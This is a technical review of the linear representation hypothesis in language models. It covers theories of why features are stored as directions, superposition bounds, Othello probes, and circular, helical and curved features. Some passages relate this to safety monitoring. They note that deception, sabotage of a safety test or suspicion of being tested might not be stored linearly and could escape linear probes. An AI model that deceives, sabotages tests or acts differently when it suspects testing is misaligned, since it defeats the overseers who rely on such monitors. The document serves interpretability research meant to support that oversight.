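Developers can check whether one feature is a direction in one model. A safety argument also has to cover features that nobody has looked for, and often later models too, so knowing why networks store features as directions would help. Researchers have offered explanations based on how layers exchange information, how language models predict the next token, and how many features fit into one activation. These explanations make linear features likely, but none rules out other kinds.

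### Directions are cheap to read and write

A neuron first takes the dot product of its weights with the activation, which is also how it can read a feature stored as a direction. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the network can therefore use such a feature immediately, whereas it would have to decode a nonlinear one first. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggested in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear features might appear because each neuron can easily pick out its own set of them, but they left a full explanation to future work.

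Layers also write to the residual stream by adding to it, so any weighted sum of the stream's coordinates splits into one contribution from each component. This is true by design, but it doesn't establish additive linearity, because components are not features. The outputs of several neurons can add up to points on a curve, so a network could still store a feature as a curve.

Another argument is based on layer normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size before the next component reads it. This would erase a feature stored in the activation's overall length but preserve one stored in its direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this among the reasons to expect linear features. But it also suggests that as models track more concepts, normalisation and superposition encourage features to share directions or spread over curved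 shapes. It calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, though it says directions approximate some features well.

### What next-token prediction favours

A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its last activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training reduces the cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

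Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their scores. If f is the last activation and g(king) is the vector for "king", then

ln [P(king) / P(queen)] = f · (g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose that in contexts that leave gender open, the male word is always three times as likely as the female one. In a model that predicts these odds correctly, f · (g(king) − g(queen)) and f · (g(man) − g(woman)) both equal ln 3, or about 1.10. If this holds for every such context, the two differences have the same dot product with every activation from those contexts. Their projections onto the space those activations span are therefore the same vector, which is a direction for gender.

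Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this for concepts with two values. The proof requires the odds to be the same whatever the other concepts are. That is true if concepts occur independently, but in real text they often don't. For example, histories of monarchies probably mention kings more often than queens.

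The second theorem from Jiang and colleagues drops this condition and relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce the penalty. In a clearly male context, "king" should score far above "queen" and "man" far above "woman", and in a clearly female context both orders should reverse. The vector from "queen" to "king" and the vector from "woman" to "man" therefore have to separate the same male contexts from the same female ones. Gradient descent is known to turn a vector on such a task towards the one direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin, so the two vectors end up parallel. The proof keeps the activations for the contexts fixed and covers only a simplified part of the training problem. However, linear structure appeared in simulations even when they generated the relations between concepts at random, and some of the theory's predictions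 also held in LLaMA-2.

Park, Choe and Veitch also work with the output step in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, and connect the resulting direction to both probes and steering. According to Lee and colleagues, this connection depends on choosing a suitable rule for measuring lengths and angles. In LLaMA-2, the method found directions for gender, plurals and translation, but not for the relation between a whole and its parts.

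### The proofs cover the last layer and the evidence comes from the middle

Both lines of theory use the step from the last activation to the token scores, so they don't cover the middle layers. Yet most of the experiments that Lee and colleagues surveyed found the clearest linear structure there. Probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Readings of place and time stop improving about halfway through the network. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer. The nonlinear representations in the survey came most often from the last layer, where the theory should apply. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

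The gap matters for safety because the proofs concern concepts that distinguish one possible next token from another, such as the gender of a noun. An intention to deceive isn't a property of a single token, and a monitor would probably look for it in the middle layers. The softmax argument gives no direct reason to expect those layers to represent such an intention as a direction.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a theory that does cover inner layers. In their simplest case, a network learns from data that varies in shape and colour. They compare the step from circle to square among red examples with the same step among blue ones, and measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the steps are parallel. For a two-layer network without nonlinear steps, they derived the alignment at the end of training:

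alignment = (1 − √(ab)) / (1 + √(ab)).

Here a is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape alone, and b is the same ratio for the training targets. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.04, the alignment is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The alignment is perfect if either ratio is zero, so a concept gets one consistent direction when either the inputs or the task treat it the same way in every context.

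Probes transfer badly when alignment is imperfect. For example, a shape probe trained on red examples might misclassify 2.3 per cent of blue ones under perfect alignment. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, it would misclassify about 16 per cent at an alignment of 0.5 if the separation and noise stayed the same.

In this theory, deeper networks align concepts better, but nonlinear activation functions weaken the alignment. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this weakening in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing nonlinearities helped probes generalise. In an image network they trained, the alignment did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1. The theory covers two concepts with symmetrically arranged data, and doesn't explain why large language models are most linear in their middle layers.

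### How many features fit

Superposition lets a model store more features than it has dimensions, and Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions this requires. Their setup has m features, at most k of them active at once, and d dimensions. Each feature has a fixed vector and a value between −1 and 1, and the activation is the sum of the vectors multiplied by their values.

If the procedure that recovers the features may be nonlinear, classical results on compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that

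d = O(k log(m/k))

dimensions are enough to recover every value perfectly. O(...) means at most a constant multiple of the expression. The decoder considers every set of feature values that would produce the activation and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest total.

If a weighted sum must return each feature with an error below ε, Garg and colleagues proved that

d = O(k² log m / ε²)

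dimensions are enough, and that

d = Ω((k² / log k) log(m/k))

are necessary. Ω(...) means at least a constant multiple, where the constant depends on ε, and this lower bound holds when ε is greater than √5 · k^(3/2) / √m.

The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so even with linear reading it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of features active at once matters much more. The table evaluates each expression for a billion features. It omits the constants, so only the growth from one column to the next is meaningful.

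| Expression | 10 features active | 100 features active | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for nonlinear reading | 184 | 1,612 | about 9 times |
| Necessary for linear reading | 800 | 35,000 | about 44 times |
| Enough for linear reading | 2,072 | 207,233 | 100 times |

The proof also gives a number of dimensions that is always enough for linear reading, 4k² ln(m) / ε². For a million features (m), ten active at once (k), and an error below 0.5 (ε), that is 4 × 100 × 13.8 / 0.25, or about 22,100 dimensions. An error below 0.5 is just small enough to tell an absent feature from a fully active one. A billion features would take about 33,200 dimensions, but doubling the number active at once would quadruple the requirement. Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 dimensions, for which the formula guarantees a million features only if no more than six are active together. That guarantee covers the worst possible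 combination of features. In typical combinations some interference cancels out, so a real model could fit more if occasional errors are acceptable.

Garg and colleagues prove the upper bound by choosing the vectors at random. Each feature gets a vector whose entries are 1/√d or −1/√d, decided by coin flips, and the same vector serves as its probe. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, so it is close to zero when d is large. With enough dimensions, every pair has a dot product smaller than ε/k, so the k active features together shift any reading by less than k × ε/k = ε.

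The proof of the lower bound uses a table with a row for each feature's probe and a column for each feature's storage vector, where each entry is the dot product of the two. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe must read its own feature. The vectors have only d entries, so the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. But Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to pick up this much interference from each of 2k other features. At least k of those push the probe's reading in the same direction, and when those k are active together, the reading is wrong by more than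 ε.

This lower bound still applies if the probe adds a constant and a standard activation function. It also keeps the same form under a less precise requirement, where each feature is either on or off and the probe only has to distinguish the two.

Limited capacity therefore doesn't prevent a network from storing features linearly as long as few are active at once, but it doesn't explain why a network would do so. A network that had to represent many features at once could save space by making some of them readable only through a nonlinear procedure. Experiments are needed to determine whether large models do this.

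### The Othello model and the wrong feature

The best-known test uses the Othello network, a small transformer. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained it to predict legal moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Nonlinear probes could recover the board position from its activations, but linear probes did poorly, so the position looked like a clear case of a nonlinear feature.

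Nanda and colleagues probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. The researchers tested their probes on 1,000 new games.

| Probe | Classes | Lowest accuracy across layers | Highest accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
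| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common content of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8 per cent accuracy. Even the 75 per cent is roughly what a probe would score if it recognised the empty squares, which average about half the board over a whole game, and guessed the colour of the rest.

Linear probes fail to recover a disc's colour because colour depends on the product of two other variables. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when s × t is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of s and t, even with a constant added, has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A linear probe for colour would therefore fail even if the network stored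 both s and t as directions, while a nonlinear probe could recover colour by multiplying them.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added vectors to the residual stream to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. An earlier, more complicated edit based on the nonlinear probe reduced the average to 0.12.

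A linear probe may fail because researchers chose the wrong feature. For example, a probe for false statements might fail in a model that instead represents whether a statement contradicts what the user believes. But if researchers may redefine a feature until a linear probe works, no counterexample can count against linearity. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and neither description is obviously the natural one.

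The Othello case offers independent reasons to prefer the new feature. It matches what the rules require, and some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies, from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent, and finds that the linear probe works even on a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* finds that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the board layout when trained on the game, though this doesn't settle whether they store it linearly.

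*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* took the result as evidence that models in general represent features linearly. The result is good evidence against giving up on linearity after one failed probe, but it comes from an eight-layer network that only has to track a 64-square board. The board directions don't explain everything that network does. Late in games, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may also use simpler shortcuts.

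### Facts and hierarchies in language models

Language models represent some facts more linearly than others, and training data may explain part of the difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single matrix and a constant vector that would turn the subject's activation in a middle layer into the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer. They then used this map to edit activations, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar, and counted how often the answer changed as intended.

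The success rate correlated strongly with how often the subject and its answer appeared together in the training data (r = 0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average success passed 90 per cent once pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could follow the OLMo models' training through saved checkpoints, and they found that how early a model reached that count made little difference.

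This study did not deliberately vary the training data, so frequency may not be the cause. There were also exceptions. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84 per cent of the time after seeing a few examples, but edits with the linear map succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Evidently, the model could produce these facts without a single linear map that worked for all of them.

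If the pattern extends beyond facts, the features auditors most want to find could be among the least linear. Text about an AI system sabotaging a particular safety test, for example, is rare, unlike text about lying. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations to future work, and their method tests for a linear map between activations, not for a feature's direction.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues applied a related method to hierarchies, such as Osaka within Japan and Japan within Eastern Asia. They covered places, people, organisations, living things and research topics in the middle layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To see whether the maps generalised, they tested them on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on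 Asia and Africa. On examples that all four models could answer, linear readings identified the correct parent in 53 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the subject area. Adding and subtracting the corresponding vectors changed the model's prediction as intended in 12 to 75 per cent of cases.

These figures are favourable because Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that the models already knew and reported settings that scored well. The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,000 to 5,000 in these models, so a hierarchy takes up a linear subspace rather than a single line. In Llama 3.1 8B, maps from one subject area could often be used to read another, but interventions with them succeeded much less often. Good readings in a new area therefore didn't guarantee that the model used the same directions there.

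### Does linearity change with model size?

Some results suggest that larger models represent concepts more linearly, at least when the concepts are abstract. Plots of LLaMA-2 activations in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) suggested that small models represent surface features of a text, while larger ones linearly represent more general ideas, possibly including truth. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a geometric account of how concepts relate to their attributes in LLaMA-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The fit improved modestly with size for animals, plants and food, and much more for events and mental concepts. Merullo and colleagues' finding that larger models had lower frequency thresholds fits the same pattern, but they warn that three models are too few for conclusions about size.

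Other comparisons show no such gain. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions for 32 scales, such as soft to hard, and compared the positions of 360 words along them with human ratings. The match was slightly better in Llama 3.2 3B than in Llama 3.1 70B. Steering along these directions had weaker effects in the larger model, which they attribute to greater resistance to steering. Sakata and colleagues also found no overall improvement with size. The largest of their models, Qwen3 14B, often had the lowest intervention scores, and they suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear.

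These studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A larger model might have a clearer direction for an abstract concept and still respond less when someone pushes its activations in that direction. The models in each comparison may differ in training as well as size.

Nobody has measured how either additive linearity or the share of features that are linear changes with model size. Measuring that share would require a complete list of a model's features, including those that linear tools miss, and no such list exists for any large language model. The largest model in these comparisons has 70 billion parameters, and nobody has published a trend for the frontier models that developers now write safety cases about.

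## Which features turn out to be circles, helices or curves?

Language models store some features on circles and curves that take up several dimensions, and in a few cases researchers have shown that the models calculate with them. The clearest examples are days of the week, months, numbers and positions in a line of text. Almost all of these examples are evidence against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not against additive linearity. The exception may be the way a model represents the mean and spread of a list of numbers, which one study examined.

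### When does a feature really need two dimensions?

Any two directions span a plane, so finding a feature in a plane doesn't show that it is inherently two-dimensional. Latitude and longitude together fill two dimensions, for example, but they are easier to understand as two separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a feature as irreducible if it can't be split into features with fewer dimensions.

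Their definition lets you rotate and shift the feature's coordinates however you like and then divide them into two groups. The feature is reducible if some choice has either of these results:

- The two groups are statistically independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Latitude and longitude might meet this condition.
- The feature turns out to be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog, each with its own direction, might be an example.

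Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned the conditions into scores. One score is the lowest mutual information found across many rotations, where mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The other is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band across the plane. In a mixture, many points have the same value along some direction, so a single band can contain all of those points.

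A circle of weekdays does well on both tests. If Monday is at (1, 0), knowing that the first coordinate is 1 tells you that the second is 0, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't make them independent. The seven days are evenly spaced, so a narrow band can hold at most two of them.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. Training penalises an autoencoder for using many dictionary entries at once, so it tends to represent a circle with many entries, each pointing to a different part of it. The researchers grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the results. Days of the week and months each formed a circle in the right order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

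The scores were less decisive than the plots. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and months fell to 105th when the two scores were combined differently. The researchers had already picked out these three groups by eye. They found few other groups that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare, usually have more than two dimensions, or were missed by the method.

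A ring in a plot can also be mistaken for a single circular feature. Prieto and colleagues found that separate month features can form a ring because certain months tend to appear together in the data. Such a ring would be a set of one-dimensional features packed closely together, but it looks much like a single feature with twelve values. For days of the week, Mistral 7B also uses the space between the days, which is some evidence of a single feature. It places "very late on Monday" further towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" further towards Sunday.

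### What one direction can tell you about a circle

Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1 and someone builds a probe from Monday's direction. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so each day's score is the cosine of its angle from Monday:

| Day | Score along Monday's direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.000 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.623 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.223 |
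| Thursday, Friday | −0.901 |

Tuesday and Sunday get the same score, but a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day. A detector for one value of a circular feature can therefore work well even though no single direction represents the whole feature.

Tilting the probe by about 13 degrees towards Tuesday gives all seven days different scores, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, and the smallest gap between two scores is 0.19. Neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart, so noise too small to matter in the plane could make the probe confuse two days. Because the order is scrambled, "two days later" is also no longer the same step for every day.

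The threshold works less well if the feature varies in strength. Engels and colleagues found that the direction along which the weekday activations varied most measured intensity, which also set the radius of the circle, so they think of the overall shape as a cone. A Tuesday 1.6 times as strong as usual would score 1.6 × 0.623, or about 1.0, and trigger the Monday detector. To avoid this, the detector would have to compare the score with the feature's overall strength, which a single weighted sum can't do.

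### Calculating with days and months

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months.

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 days and 12 months right, so although GPT-2 has the circles, it evidently can't use them for this task. The two larger models do no better than chance when the same problem appears as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

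The researchers then edited the circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained a probe to map each activation to its day's position on a circle, moved that position to another day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average across the prompts. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five dimensions along which the activations varied most. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

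The plane that the autoencoder found also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the researchers measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. The average was −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to that layer and −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane. When they used both at layer 6 instead, the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.029), but the autoencoder's plane still reached −2.32. The plane may therefore be closer to what the model uses than a circle fitted to one layer's data.

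In another test, they moved the activation to points throughout the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius. Mistral's answers depended on the angle. This fits one part of additive linearity, the claim that scaling a contribution changes its intensity and not its meaning. The experiments provide less evidence about whether a day's contribution adds to the rest of the activation, because the main edit replaced the rest with an average.

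Engels and colleagues present the circles as a challenge only to the idea that features are one-dimensional. Their revised superposition hypothesis still treats an activation as a sum of sparse features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, but it lets each subspace have more than one dimension.

### Counting characters to break a line

The most detailed study of a curved feature is about how a model predicts line breaks. Many documents in a model's training data have lines of limited width, so predicting the next token includes predicting where lines break. Tokens don't come labelled with their length, so the model has to count the characters since the last line break, work out the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

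Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to the correct line breaks at every width.

The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 per cent of the variation between them. A linear probe on the residual stream after the first layers could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 means that it explains all the variation. A linear probe can therefore be accurate even when the feature is not a single direction.

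A linear probe can recover a count perfectly even when the model stores it on a helix. If the count t is stored at (cos t, sin t, t), a probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers t. But later parts of the model may rely on the first two coordinates, which give the position around the helix. Deleting the probe's direction would leave those two coordinates intact, along with much of the information about the count.

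Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it had a large effect on predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. They also tested a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count. Making this edit only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

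### Why a single line would not be enough

The model compares the character count with the line width using attention heads, which score pairs of tokens by taking dot products. If each quantity were a single number along one direction, the dot product would essentially multiply the two, and no threshold on the product could indicate that a line is nearly full. For example, 45 characters in a 50-character line give 2,250, while 40 characters in an 80-character line give 3,200, even though the second line has far more room left.

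Rotation solves this. Suppose both quantities lie on circles where a full turn stands for 160 characters, and a head shifts one circle by 5 characters relative to the other. The score is now the cosine of the angle that remains between them:

- For 45 characters in a 50-character line, the two points line up exactly and the score is 1.
- For 40 characters in an 80-character line, they are 35 characters apart, or 79 degrees, and the score is about 0.20.

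Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar with more complicated curves. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the character-count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

One gentle circle gives poor resolution, though. In the example, 40 characters in a 50-character line would still score 0.98, barely below the score for 45. The model improves resolution by using curves that bend more sharply and several heads with different shifts. One head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but the outputs of the others distinguish the two cases.

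Resolution also helps explain why the model doesn't represent the count along a straight line. To keep 150 counts far enough apart on one line, the model would need activations of hugely different sizes, and the normalisation steps between layers would undo much of that difference. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, whereas a curve that bends through only six keeps neighbouring counts distinct.

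This is all compatible with additive linearity, and parts of the mechanism seem to depend on it. The edit described above works by subtracting one count's contribution and adding another's. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues added the average vectors for the two quantities and found that a flat boundary separated the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

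The study also shows how a search for features can go wrong. The researchers began by training one-dimensional probes, but this failed because they didn't yet know which quantities the model tracked or where it stored them. They made progress after using dictionary features to find the right variables. If a linear probe had worked well, they could easily have stopped investigating too early.

### The counting curve in open models

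Few outsiders can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so it matters whether open models show the same thing. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and repeated much of the analysis on several model families. The table shows results for four models at the layer where the linear probe worked best. The last column measures how consistently the path through the points turns in the same direction as the count increases. An irregular path would score about half.

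| Model | Best layer | R² of linear probe | Variation in top three dimensions | Steps turning the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 57.7% |

The strong models have smooth, ordered curves, but these are simpler than Haiku's, with most of the variation in three dimensions instead of six. The linear probes are less accurate and work best in later layers. Size doesn't explain which models learn the task, since Pythia-410m placed 63.8 per cent of line breaks correctly and the larger GPT-2 XL placed 19.7 per cent. T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from training data.

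This reproduces the shape but not the mechanism, because T-Tech didn't test the effect of editing the curve. Using one line width also leaves it unclear what the curve represents. If every line has room for 150 characters, the number used and the number remaining always add up to 150, so probing can't show which of them the model represents.

Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* suggests that ordered quantities don't always produce clean curves. They studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They found clean curves when a model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. This difference can't fully explain when clean curves appear,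 because counting characters across a line also combines many positions and still produces a clean curve.

### Adding numbers on a helix

Numbers have a size and repeating patterns, such as the last digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent both at once. They describe each number from 0 to 99 with a line for its size and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call the combined shape a generalised helix. The numbers 7 and 17, for instance, share a position on the first three circles but differ on the line and the last circle.

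Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the circle for 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72, the position of 2. This gives the last digit of 12. The circle for 100 and the line give the rest of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J one problem, inserting the activation for a number from a second problem, and measuring how much the score of the second problem's answer rose. They then repeated the test twice, first inserting only the part of the activation that the helix describes, then only the same number of dimensions chosen to capture the most variation.

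| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Same number of top dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Divide by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Find the remainder after dividing by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix has 86 per cent of the effect of the whole activation. It does worse than the generic dimensions on division, multiplication and the equation, so numbers probably have other structure that the helix doesn't capture.

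In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for their sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that step. The evidence for the sum's helix is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

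The products in that identity are part of the computation that creates the new feature, so they don't count against additivity. The activation at the last token still fits a sum of three helices well, one for each number and one for the answer. Scaling causes no conflict either, because the circles in the fitted formula have a fixed size, so no number's point is a multiple of another's. The helix therefore contradicts one-dimensionality and supports additive linearity, at least for small sums.

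### Why a feature might take the shape it does

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a general theory of feature manifolds. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. The set might be a single point, an interval such as the years of a century, or a loop such as the colour wheel. They then assume that an activation has the form

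activation = sum over the features present of (strength × direction for the feature's value).

Here a feature's direction changes with its value, whereas in the one-dimensional case it is fixed. The theory's first hypothesis is that directions correspond continuously and one-to-one to values, so an interval of values must become a curve of directions, and a loop of values a loop of directions.

This explains the type of shape but not why it bends through extra dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending lets the next layer compute more functions of the value with a weighted sum. Suppose a model stores a value z between 0 and 1 only as z. Any weighted sum then rises or falls steadily with z, so a threshold can separate high values from low ones but can't pick out the middle. If the model stores (z, z²) instead, a neuron can compute z − z², which peaks at z = 0.5, and respond only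 to values near the middle. Storing further powers of z would allow more complicated responses but take more dimensions.

The second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the angle between directions reflects how far apart the values are. Modell and colleagues proved that, if this holds, distances along the curve are proportional to distances between the values. They tested this on years in GPT-2 and on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model. The years fell along the curve in nearly perfect order, but recent years were more spread out than the theory predicted for an ordinary timeline.

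They got a much better fit, with a correlation of 0.99, by measuring time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. This scale makes sense for a model whose training data probably contains more about recent years. The better fit is weaker evidence for the theory than a prediction made in advance, because they chose the new scale after the first one had failed. The match was also good for dates (0.97) but weaker for colours.

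The theory assumes that features add together, so these tests can't show that they do. The tests also don't edit a model's activations, so they can't show that a model uses the curves.

### When two curves do not add up

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence against additivity in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and had it predict the next one. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the distribution. The model had therefore estimated both the mean and the standard deviation, or spread, of the numbers. The researchers call these estimates the model's belief about the data.

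As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. As the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500, they traced another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Similar shapes appeared in other Llama models and in models from the LFM and OLMo families.

Linear probes could still identify which of nine means the model had inferred, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 was worse at separating neighbouring means the further they were from that range. So the model has no single direction for "a higher mean" that works equally well everywhere. Moving activations in a straight line from one mean towards another also widened the model's predictions. Moving them along the curve largely avoided this.

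So far, this contradicts only one-dimensionality. Sarfati and colleagues then tested whether the two curves combine by addition. If they do, one can predict the activation for a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 200 in three steps:

1. Start from the average activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.
2. Add the shift that takes the mean from 500 to 700.
3. Add the shift that takes the standard deviation from 100 to 200.

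Predictions made this way didn't match the measured activations. The shift for a new mean seems to depend on the standard deviation, possibly because the two interact nonlinearly.

Whether this refutes additive linearity depends on what counts as a feature. If the mean and the standard deviation are two features, it does, because their contributions don't add. But one could also call the whole distribution a single feature whose values form a curved surface, and its contribution might still add to those of everything else in the activation. Sarfati and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

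The second reading preserves additivity by merging features that interact. As with the Othello probes, nothing could refute additivity if researchers may redefine features freely, so merging helps only if the groups stay small. For instance, researchers could study suspicion of being tested together with one or two variables it interacted with, but they would have a much harder time if it interacted with hundreds.

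### Do deception, intent or refusal have such a shape?

None of the studies that found these circles and curves examined deception, intent or refusal, and no published work appears to show that deception or intent forms a circle or curve. Refusal comes closest, because some researchers have found a cone of directions that control it. But all the directions in the cone produce the same behaviour, whereas the points on a weekday circle stand for different days.

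This absence is weak evidence that the concepts are one-dimensional. Days, years and character counts have a known order, so researchers could label every example and look for a shape that followed that order. There is no agreed scale for deception. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their geometric approach is difficult to apply to concepts without an obvious parameter, and Modell and colleagues expect the same problem with emotions.

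The results also may not carry over to deception. Rotating one quantity against another helps a model do arithmetic on a calendar or in a line of text, but deception may not need any comparable calculation. If a model only needs to represent whether it is deceiving someone, one direction may be enough.

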